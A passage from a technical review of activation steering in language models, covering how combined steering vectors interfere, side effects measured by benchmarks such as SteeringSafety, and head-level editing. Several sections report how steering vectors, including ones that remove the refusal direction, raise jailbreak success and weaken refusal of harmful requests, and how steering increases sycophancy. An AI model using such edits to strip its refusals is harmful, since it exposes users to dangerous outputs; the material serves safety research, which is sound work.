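| A separate vector for each test | 90.43 | 39.17 | 95 |
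| Average of the three directions | 72.59 | 5 | 61 |
| One direction from pooled examples | 71.08 | 10 | 63 |

Combining the vectors eliminated gains of 14 to 28 points. The further drop below the unsteered model is much less certain, because it is only 1 to 6 points. The drop from 10.83% to 10% is one answer out of 120, and the drop from 67% to 61% is 12 out of 200. Neither 72.59% nor 71.08% matches a whole number of answers out of 209, so the combined runs may have covered slightly different questions.

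The model largely kept its general abilities with the combined vectors. Its MMLU score fell by about 1 point, and its score on a common-sense test rose slightly. But in the sample answers, it mostly answered as it would without steering. It agreed that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, picked a side on government regulation, and refused to explain how best to carry out a risky plan. With the separate vectors, it got all three right.

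Xiao and colleagues think the directions lost their task-specific meaning when they were mixed. That describes the failure but doesn't explain its cause, and there are several possibilities.

### Overlap and unequal length

Suppose u₁, u₂ and so on are trait directions of length 1, and a researcher adds each one at its own strength α. The reading for trait i then changes by

shift of trait i = αᵢ + Σ αⱼ cos(i, j)

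where the sum runs over all the other traits and cos(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the cosines are 0 and each trait gets exactly the push meant for it. Otherwise, part of each push spills over into the other traits. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) calls this geometric leakage. At a cosine of 0.7, 70% of the push toward one trait leaks into the other.

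*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The concise and expert vectors had a cosine of −0.45. If someone adds both at a strength of 1, each trait gets 55% of the intended push (1 − 0.45). The casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46, so each trait would get 146%, which could be enough to damage the text.

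Most pairs of the same researchers' 13 personality trait vectors were close to perpendicular, but deception and dishonesty had a cosine of 0.76, and honesty and dishonesty had one of about −0.52. If dishonesty were simply the reverse of honesty, the second cosine would be −1, so at least one of the two vectors must contain a good deal besides the trait in its name. *PERSONA* (2026) also found personality vectors to be roughly perpendicular. In its experiments, steering a model toward nervousness raised carelessness too, but only by 18% as much.

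The cosine between two directions may differ from layer to layer. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the directions for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

A second problem is that the vectors differ in length. The length of a difference-of-means vector depends on the examples used to compute it, and the longest vector has the most influence in a plain sum. Among the personality vectors, layer 7 had the widest spread, with the longest 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio was only 1.4 in layer 14 and 1.6 in layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer.

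When two steering vectors point in partly opposite directions and differ in length, adding both can reverse the effect of the shorter one. In a hypothetical example with figures taken from different sets of vectors, one vector has length 1, the other has length 2.8, and the cosine between them is −0.45. Adding both shifts the shorter vector's trait by 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so the model shows less of that trait than before. The longer vector's trait still shifts by 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35. Scaling both vectors to length 1 would make each shift 0.55, but they would still partly cancel each other.

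### Averaging and pooling

Averaging weakens every vector, even without overlap. The average of three perpendicular directions of length 1 shifts each trait by only a third.

The log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what a third of a push should achieve. The separate vector for harmless requests raised the share of answers from 67% to 95%, an increase of 2.24 in log odds. A third of that increase would have raised the share to 81%. The same calculation gives 82% for false premises and 17% for neutrality, but the averaged vector scored 61%, 73% and 5% on the three requirements. A small push in the right direction should still help a little, so weakening alone can't explain results below those of the unsteered model.

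Overlap can't fully explain them either. Let m be the average of the three directions. The shift of each trait is m · uᵢ, and the three shifts add up to

m · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) = 3‖m‖²

The sum of the three shifts is never negative, so the averaged vector cannot lower all three readings at the same layer, and if it lowers two, it must raise the third. With vectors of unequal length, the same argument works for a weighted sum of the shifts. Either some of the small drops are noise, or the averaged vector caused harm that the readings don't measure. For each requirement, the average contained a third of that requirement's own vector and a third of each of the other two, including anything those two contained besides their traits.

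Running PCA on pooled examples can lose more than taking a difference of means, because PCA returns only the direction with the most variation. For their own method, Xiao and colleagues prepared 1,770 examples on false premises, 574 on preferences and 1,202 on harmless requests. Suppose these examples were pooled, and each contributed a difference of 1 along its own requirement's axis, with the three axes perpendicular. Without centring, the sum of squares along each axis would equal its number of examples, so PCA would return the axis for false premises and drop the other two requirements completely. A difference of means would keep about 50%, 16% and 34% of the three shifts.

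This would have left the model good at correcting false premises, but it wasn't. Pooling can also lose every requirement at once. Suppose the examples in all three tasks also vary along a shared nuisance axis, such as formality, with an average squared difference of 0.6. Within each task, the requirement's axis has the larger total, for instance 1,770 against 1,062 on false premises. Once the examples are pooled, the nuisance axis has a total of 0.6 × 3,546 ≈ 2,128, more than any requirement's axis. PCA then returns a direction unrelated to all three requirements. This would explain why none of the gains survived, though it remains a conjecture about this experiment.

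### Refusing one question and answering another

A model must refuse more often to improve on the neutrality test but less often to improve on the test of harmless requests. If refusal depends on a single direction, a constant vector that raises neutrality from 10.83% to 39.17% multiplies the odds of refusal by 5.3 on every prompt. The refusal rate on harmless requests would then rise from 33% to 72%.

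The contrast pairs that Xiao and colleagues made for their own method show how the two aims can clash. In the example on preferences, the good reply begins "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", and the bad one begins "Sure!" In the example on harmless requests, the bad reply begins with an apology and the good one starts with the answer. If the directions mostly captured how a reply opens, they would be nearly opposite, and averaging would cancel them.

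However, the averaged vector's effects don't match this simple account. It lowered refusals on preference questions from 10.83% to 5% and raised them on harmless requests from 33% to 39%, and both changes went the wrong way. They amount to only about 7 and 12 answers, so they may be noise. If they are real, refusal depends on at least partly different directions in the hidden states for the two kinds of question, and another constant vector might move both refusal rates the right way.

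### When a single vector can work

Suppose each requirement i depends on the reading along its own direction uᵢ, and a researcher wants to change that reading by a chosen amount sᵢ. A single vector x that does this must satisfy uᵢ · x = sᵢ for every requirement. Such a vector always exists if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even if they aren't perpendicular.

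The shortest such vector is

x = UG⁻¹s

where the columns of U are the directions, G is the table of cosines between them (the Gram matrix), and s lists the wanted shifts. Its length is √(sᵀG⁻¹s). For two directions with cosine ρ, the length is √(2/(1 + ρ)) to raise both readings by 1, and √(2/(1 − ρ)) to raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1.

| Cosine ρ | Length needed to raise both | Length needed to raise one and lower the other |
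| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.45 | 1.91 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.46 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| 0.76 | 1.07 | 2.89 |
| 0.87 | 1.03 | 3.92 |

For the concise and expert tones, adding each vector at a strength of 1/0.55 = 1.82 instead of 1 gives both traits their full push. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses similar algebra. It converts the part of the hidden state in the span of the trait directions into one coordinate per trait, changes the coordinates, and converts the result back. The conversion requires inverting a matrix, which is possible whenever the directions are linearly independent.

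In practice, the magnitude of the steering vector, the accuracy of the directions and the variety of inputs limit how well one vector can carry three requirements. The number of dimensions is not a limit, because hidden states have thousands of them.

When the directions for two traits have a cosine of 0.87, raising one trait and lowering the other by the same amount takes a vector 3.9 times as long as moving just one trait by that amount. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, damage to ordinary prediction grows with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small, so the longer vector would do about 15 times as much damage if damage depended only on length. Damage also increases with the number of requirements when their directions are perpendicular. Moving n of them by 1 each takes a vector of length √n, so the expected damage grows in proportion to n.

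**Accuracy.** The true directions can only be estimated, and a long vector magnifies the errors. If an estimated direction is 10 degrees off, the shift along the true one can differ from its target by up to 0.17 times the length of x. This difference is at most 0.25 for two perpendicular directions, but it can reach 0.68 at a cosine of 0.87, where a planned shift of 1 could turn out to be 0.32. Estimates may be off by more than 10 degrees, since Braun and colleagues got very different vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt.

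The cosines between steering vectors can also mislead, because the direction that best pushes a model toward a trait may not be the one that its later layers read. If the two differ, how much steering one trait affects another depends on the angle between the first trait's steering vector and the second trait's reading direction, which those cosines don't measure. Bartoszcze and colleagues also warn that, because a model's many features overlap, one edit may strengthen or cancel another in ways that are hard to foresee.

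The vector x is the same for every prompt, so it can't help when two kinds of prompt need opposite changes along the same direction. This is one reason some newer methods, such as sparse activation control, edit different parts of the model for each requirement, while others, such as ORBIT, let the edit depend on the token.

### Combining vectors in practice

Researchers knew of the problem before the experiment on three requirements. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made difference-of-means vectors for five behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. On questions with two possible answers, every vector except the one for sycophancy worked when applied by itself.

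The researchers then combined the five vectors into one in eight ways. They took the sum or the mean, with or without multiplying each vector by its own best strength, and either added or subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost its effect under all eight combinations. For opposition to immigration, adding the combined vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised it, the reverse of the intended effect. Some combinations made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

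Applying the five vectors at layers 11 to 15 worked better. The effects on short-sightedness and wealth-seeking were about as large as with single vectors, but the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. At moderate strength, next-token accuracy on ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

van der Weij and colleagues conclude that separate layers disturb each vector less. But the residual stream carries every added vector forward, so after layer 15 it contains roughly the sum of all five in either case. Part of the advantage may come from tuning. The researchers tried 81 overall strengths for the separate layers, whereas each combined vector came in only a few fixed sizes.

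Later work supports the view that layer and strength matter. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, added vectors for output language and for conciseness in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The vectors were roughly perpendicular, and applying each at its own best layer could produce both effects at once. The combination became less reliable at later layers, where the cosine between the two vectors rose. However, one reply that the paper presents as a success, a ten-word German answer about vaccines, contains two grammatical errors.

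### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, July 2026) tests combinations drawn from a much larger set of traits. It uses difference-of-means vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme and emojis, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These preferences have little to do with honesty, safety or fairness. But the benchmark they come from groups them into sets that one user might want together, so any conflict is more likely to come from the steering than from the requests.

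For each vector, the researchers searched two layers and a range of strengths. Using a language model as the judge, they kept the setting that expressed the trait most while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. In both models, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. The ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay format, the style of a tweet, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and the third person.

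The researchers suggest that steering works best for traits that models often show anyway and that affect a whole text. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a constant vector pushes every token equally.

Many vectors also had a weaker effect when the task changed. The researchers had extracted and tuned them on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them for writing emails and summarising documents. The effect dropped most for summaries. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different judge and a scale from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 100.

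To test combinations without this complication, the researchers went back to the original questions and judge and applied two vectors at a time. They compared four methods:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both.
- **Different layers:** apply each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own best strength, then average them.
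- **Unit-length mean:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by a fixed strength.

Each cell in the table gives the average trait score, then the change from steering with one vector, then coherence.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 / −28.5 / 36.8 | 56.5 / −15.7 / 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 / −26.6 / 40.5 | 53.0 / −18.9 / 47.7 |
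| Tuned mean | 45.4 / −29.9 / 47.9 | 52.3 / −19.9 / 65.0 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 / −40.1 / 97.0 | 46.2 / −25.7 / 94.5 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 / −20.1 / 75.9 | 49.2 / −22.7 / 87.6 |

Every method reduced trait expression by at least 15 points. The first three also lowered average coherence to well below 75, although the researchers had tuned each vector separately to keep it above that level. Vectors that are each as strong as they can be while keeping the model coherent are too strong when combined. The three methods may look alike partly because they are often identical. When two traits have different best layers, orthogonalising and the tuned mean both reduce to applying each vector at its own layer.

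The unit-length mean kept the text coherent by limiting the total change to the hidden states, but one trait often came out stronger than the other even though both vectors had the same length.

The researchers then applied up to four vectors to the emails and summaries. Trait expression fell under every method as they added vectors, and with four, it scored zero or below under most methods. Under the unit-length mean, coherence rose with the number of vectors because averaging weakened the push. Subbiah and colleagues fixed the strength at twice the average length of a vector. If the vectors are perpendicular, each of two traits then gets a push of one average length, but each of four traits gets only half of that. The total push also shrinks by about 30%. Much of the decline in trait expression under this method therefore comes from leaving the strength unchanged, and the researchers say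 that it probably needs to rise with each added trait.

Retuning the strength for every combination doesn't solve the problem. Ghasemi and colleagues steered with plain sums of vectors and, for each combination, chose the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. They tested five tones and five personality traits in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they steered toward one trait at a time, between 93% and 100% of the targeted traits improved, depending on the model and the set of traits. The range fell to 29% to 58% with two traits at a time, and was 28% to 58% with three.

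The judge may have exaggerated this decline. In the smallest model, the average tone score without steering was 3.80 out of 10 when the judge rated one tone at a time, but 5.22 when it rated three. The same five tones appeared equally often in both cases, so the averages should have matched. The judge seems to score tones differently when it rates several together, which could hide some real improvements.

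### Which pairs fail

Averages over many combinations also hide large differences between pairs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3 8B, adding both vectors at layer 20. It compared each trait's score, out of 100, with the score from steering toward that trait alone. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong and lost no more than 20 points. In 67, one trait dominated while the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both collapsed.

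All 40 collapses occurred among the 120 pairs in which the unsteered model hardly showed either trait, so a third of those pairs failed completely. When the model already showed one trait strongly, the worst outcome was that steering favored that trait over the other, which happened in 22 of 48 pairs.

Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the highest strength they had tested, so some of the pairs that collapsed might not have done so at a lower strength. The pattern is still awkward for operators, who mostly want to steer a model toward traits it lacks.

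## How steering for one requirement changes the others

A single steering vector can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, steering a model against hallucination may shift the political views it expresses. Researchers call this entanglement. It affects even operators who steer for only one thing, unlike interference, in which vectors applied together weaken each other.

### Measuring side effects

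Siu and colleagues built the SteeringSafety benchmark to measure entanglement, meaning how steering for one behaviour changes others. Its latest version has 18 datasets in nine areas: refusal, two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, factual honesty, and moral and political judgement.

Let y be a model's score on a dataset without steering, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y′ its score with steering. The benchmark computes

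effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the targeted datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over the untargeted datasets)

Suppose a vector changes four untargeted scores by +3, −4, 0 and −12 percentage points. The squares are 9, 16, 0 and 144. Their average is 42.25, and the square root of that, the entanglement, is 6.5 points. A plain average of the changes would be −3.25, because the gain would offset part of the losses. The root mean square counts every change, including improvements, and gives large changes the most weight. Random variation in the answers also raises it, since squares can't be negative.

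The benchmark also reports the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which can be misleading because effectiveness is a share of the remaining room for improvement, while entanglement is in raw points. If the vector in the example raised its target score from 90% to 92%, it would close a fifth of the gap to 100%. The ratio would be a favorable 0.2/0.065, or about 3, even though the typical side effect of 6.5 points would be more than three times as large as the 2-point gain.

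### Five methods on three models

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models away from hallucination and bias, and toward answering harmful requests, so a high score on refusal means the attack succeeded. They left out steering toward refusal because it tends to make a model refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

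Each cell in the table gives the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. A negative ratio means steering moved the target behaviour the wrong way. The dash marks a missing result.

| Method | Reducing hallucination | Removing refusal | Reducing bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project out the difference of means | −0.66 / 0.30 / 0.49 | – / 6.70 / 4.62 | 5.22 / 5.61 / 6.88 |
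| Set its reading to the negative examples' average | −0.96 / 0.33 / 1.20 | 5.96 / 7.91 / 9.68 | 2.00 / 4.19 / 2.15 |
| Add the difference of means | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.90 / 0.17 | −0.41 / 4.26 / −0.05 |
| Add a PCA direction at one layer | −0.79 / 1.76 / 0.58 | −0.25 / 0.54 / 0.20 | 1.77 / 2.13 / 5.31 |
| Add PCA directions at many layers (LAT) | −0.31 / 0.20 / 0.92 | −0.73 / −0.29 / 0.31 | 7.05 / 1.42 / 8.37 |

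No method was best for every target. The two methods that remove or reset a reading were far better than the others at removing refusal. For hallucination, 13 of the 15 ratios are below 1, and four of the five methods made Gemma hallucinate more. The high ratios for bias come with small gains, since every method closed less than 20% of the gap.

Scores for social behaviours fell most, by up to 76 points. Removing refusal made all three models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. It also lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26 points, with severe losses in Llama and negligible ones in Qwen. Reasoning changed little, with an average entanglement below 2 points whichever behaviour the researchers targeted.

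Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political leaning to the left and Llama's to the right. The shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right. An operator therefore can't assume that a vector will have the same political side effects in one model as in another.

Screening out vectors that disturb ordinary text reduces entanglement, which often more than doubled without this screen. Conditional steering, which edits the hidden states only when a prompt looks relevant, also reduced side effects in most cases. But when used against one kind of hallucination in Llama, it still made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgements.

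### A wider map of side effects

*SteeringSafety* covers a handful of targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours, from giving examples to detecting harmful intent. They used two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions, so pushing the hidden states in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effects.

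One pattern, how elaborate the replies were, accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model. Some vectors added examples, explanations and suggestions, while others made replies terser. This is partly expected, because many of the 67 behaviours involve writing more. But about half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact after the researchers removed the pattern.

The side effects between two behaviours can also depend on which one is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Even the best version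 of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

### How unrelated vectors weaken refusal

Safety researchers worry most that steering will, as a side effect, make models refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then measured how often the steered models answered harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks.

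Depending on the steering vector, the success rate of jailbreak attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points. Unsurprisingly, a sycophancy vector generally made attacks more successful. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful, and the reason for this is less clear.

The researchers' explanation is that the vectors overlap with the refusal direction r, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. For each model, they fitted the line

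change in attack success per unit of steering strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

to its steering vectors v. A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from refusal make attacks more successful. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Model | γ₁ | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −125.2 | 0.85 |
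| Qwen2.5 14B | −180.7 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −193.4 | 0.88 |

In the largest model, a 0.1 decrease in a vector's cosine with the refusal direction is associated with a rise of about 19 points in attack success per unit of steering strength. The fit is strong in every model except the smallest. However, these results come from the jailbreak with the clearest pattern, and judging by the p-value for the smallest model, each line is fitted to only about nine vectors.

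The paper concludes that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Another possible explanation is that larger models have longer vectors. The researchers did not rescale the vectors before adding them, so a longer vector with the same cosine would shift the hidden state further along the refusal direction.

Despite this strong correlation, subtracting from each vector its component along r reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Another possibility is that the cosine mostly reflects some other property of the vectors.

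Ong and colleagues, however, found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal in their three models. The correlations were between −0.22 and −0.11, when overlap should have produced positive ones. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, so different models can't fully explain the conflict. But one team counted successful attacks, while the other had a judge rate how strictly the model treated borderline requests, many of them harmless. The vectors also represented different behaviours. For an operator, the safest reading is that a strongly negative cosine is a warning, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that a vector is safe.

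Even steering toward a harmless goal can make a model easier to jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect in tests that included a vector for a data format.

### Heads shared by hallucination and refusal

Making a model more truthful can also make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that edit hidden states to make answers more truthful, inference-time intervention and TruthX. Both made Llama 3 8B more likely to answer harmful requests.

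The researchers then looked for a single direction behind the trade-off by training a small add-on matrix to make the model give wrong answers, rather than by using contrast pairs. Because the matrix had rank 1, its output lay along only one direction, which they took to represent hallucination. Steering the opposite way should make the model more truthful. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of harmful requests the model answered in two test sets.

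| Strength toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA (%) | AdvBench (%) | StrongReject (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed until refusal began to collapse. General damage to the model could explain part of the collapse, since one sample reply opens with "I'm't excited to talk about". But the model also became more accurate, which shouldn't happen if it were badly damaged, so damage probably doesn't explain the whole collapse.

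To find the cause, the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time. For each head, they computed

C = drop in log-probability of the wrong answer − drop in log-probability of the right answer

If switching off a head lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, then C is 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. They found the heads that support refusal the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. Some heads supported both wrong answers and refusals. Steering toward truthfulness weakened these heads, which would explain why the model also refused less. Switching off the top 20 shared heads in the unsteered model also made it answer more harmful requests.

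Two features of the experiments weaken this evidence. Both searches used multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with A or B, so the shared heads might just help it choose a letter. The researchers also selected the 20 heads partly because they support refusal, so switching them off should weaken refusal whether or not they are involved in hallucination. A fairer comparison would be to switch off 20 refusal heads that play no part in hallucination.

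The same paper also tested fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights instead of editing its hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on harmless common-sense questions raised the share of AdvBench requests it answered from 0.8% to 9.2%. Training only small add-on matrices raised the share to 2.9%. The researchers think fine-tuning also weakens the shared heads.

Their remedy applies to fine-tuning. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They use it to find features in the shared heads that are involved in refusal but not in hallucination. At each training step, they then remove from the weight update g the part that lies in the space S spanned by those features:

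g⊥ = g − (projection of g onto S)

With this change, the fine-tuned model answered 0.6% of AdvBench requests and averaged 75.1% on common-sense and reasoning tasks, compared with 76.4% for ordinary add-on matrices. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into a tenth of the training data, the change reduced the share of AdvBench requests answered from 55% to 4%. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left it at 40%, so the choice of features matters. These results don't show that the change would make a steering vector safer.

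### Shared directions, shared heads or imperfect pairs

Entanglement has at least three possible causes, which can occur together. The trait and the side effect may depend on overlapping directions. They may depend on the same attention heads, even if the directions differ. Or the contrast pairs may differ in something besides the trait, so the vector includes a component that the trait doesn't need.

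Removing the overlap between two vectors is the most direct test of shared directions. Besides the modest result for refusal, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the overlap between the vectors for a targeted and an untargeted behaviour at every layer, but steering still produced the untargeted behaviour at rates as high as 80%. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for traits such as autonomy and persistence barely overlapped, with no cosine above 0.086, but steering toward one trait still affected others.

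These tests leave out the directions that later layers read, which may differ from the steering directions. Ong and colleagues allowed for this. They trained a probe r for each behaviour at a later layer and a matrix W that predicts how a push at the steering layer will arrive there. Their forecast of the side effect is

(Wv) · r

where v is the steering vector. Since v and r play different roles, the forecast can differ between steering A and measuring B and steering B and measuring A.

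For held-out vectors, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. When the researchers instead fitted the reading directions to data from other steered runs, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Shared directions therefore seem to explain a good part of entanglement, if one compares the steering vector with the directions that later layers read. The forecast is less useful for predicting whether a large side effect will be an increase or a decrease. It was right 68% to 78% of the time, hardly better than the cosine's 66% to 75%.

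If side effects come partly from imperfect pairs of examples, two vectors for the same trait can have different side effects. Siu and colleagues saw this when they steered Llama against unsupported claims. Adding a PCA direction also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while adding a difference-of-means vector made it do so more often. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the examples may not be the only cause. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* provides more direct evidence, since some of its examples of warmth and sycophancy seemed to contain both traits.

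Testing a steering vector only on its target trait is unlikely to reveal side effects on other traits. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the steering effect hardly changed. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same trait, and some may have side effects that others lack.

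Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a version of each vector that keeps the trait without making the model less safe. They used optimization to find one direction to remove. The optimization rewarded refusals of harmful requests and limited both changes to the trait and extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, across three traits and seven attack settings.

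| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The edited vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. They also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimization. Steering toward these traits therefore doesn't have to reduce safety, which is evidence against the idea that the trait and the loss of refusal depend on exactly the same directions or heads.

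Removing a direction from a vector can add a push that wasn't there before, so the paper's conclusion that the original vectors contained a separate harmful part doesn't follow. For example, v = (1, 0) has no effect on the second axis, but removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) from it leaves (0.36, −0.48), which pushes quite hard along that axis. The optimization could have strengthened refusal in this way, and attacks on the two Qwen models did become less successful than without steering. But a simple push toward refusal can't explain the results either, because attacks on those models also became less successful when Li and Kasneci subtracted the edited vectors.

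A cleaner test of imperfect pairs would change only the examples. Goyal and Daumé came closest to this when they tried to protect justified refusals by adding them to the training examples, but doing so was not enough, at least for a trait so close to refusal.

To test the shared-heads explanation, researchers would need to steer a model toward truthfulness while holding the shared heads' outputs at their unsteered values. If the model became more truthful and still refused harmful requests, the shared heads would be responsible for the trade-off. If refusal still collapsed, something else would be the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues switched the heads off in an unsteered model, which can't show which of these is true.

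## Methods for steering several requirements at once

If honesty, safety and fairness depend on different parts of a model, a researcher can edit those parts separately instead of adding one vector for all three. Xiao and colleagues tried this after finding that averaging or pooling their three directions eliminated the gains. Other methods still edit the whole hidden state but combine the vectors differently, and a few train an extra component to choose the edit.

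### Editing a few attention heads for each requirement

Xiao and colleagues call their method sparse activation control, because it edits only a few attention heads. To find them, they use path patching, which measures how much one part of a model contributes to an answer. It needs pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but get opposite responses. For example, a model may refuse "How to kill a Python process" but answer "How to stop a Python process". For each head, the procedure is:

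1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but give this one head the output it had on the second prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original values.
3. Measure how much the logit of the model's original next token changes, as a share of its original value.

A head matters for refusal if swapping its output makes the refusing token much less likely. The researchers averaged this effect over ten pairs. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but the search takes a lot of compute. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 1,600 heads, so testing each one on ten pairs takes about 16,000 runs per task.

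The next step is to record the outputs of the important heads on contrast examples and fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each side of the contrast. Each Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the outputs spread around the mean. If μ⁻ and Σ⁻ describe the unwanted side and μ⁺ and Σ⁺ the wanted side, the edit replaces a head's output x with

x′ = (Σ⁺)^(1/2) (Σ⁻)^(−1/2) (x − μ⁻) + μ⁺

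In one dimension, suppose the unwanted outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wanted ones have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. An output of 3 is one standard deviation above the unwanted mean, so the formula moves it to 13, one standard deviation above the wanted mean. Adding the difference of means would give 11. If both sets of outputs had the same covariance, the formula would just add the difference of means.

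Xiao and colleagues preferred this to PCA because the first principal component accounted for less than 30% of the variance in most of the ten most important heads. The neutrality score was about 10 points lower with PCA. But the formula assumes that x comes from the unwanted side. In the example, an output of 10, already typical of the wanted side, would become 34.

While the model generates text, the method edits only the chosen heads. If a head matters for two tasks, the method fits its Gaussians to the combined examples from both. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

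| Test | No steering | One task at a time | All three tasks together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False premises corrected (%) | 76.56 | 89.47 | 86.12 |
| Neutral on preferences (%) | 10.83 | 62.5 | 53.75 |
| Harmless requests answered (%) | 67 | 96 | 88.5 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 52.45 | 51.37 | 50.80 |

Combining the tasks lowered each score by 3 to 9 points, but all three stayed well above the unsteered model's. The model also refused more preference questions and fewer harmless requests. A constant shift along a single refusal direction can't do both, but this edit can because it depends on the head's output and therefore on the prompt. For a harmless question about the history of an LGBTQ+ term, the edit changed the token that one head's output favoured from "sorry" to "yes".

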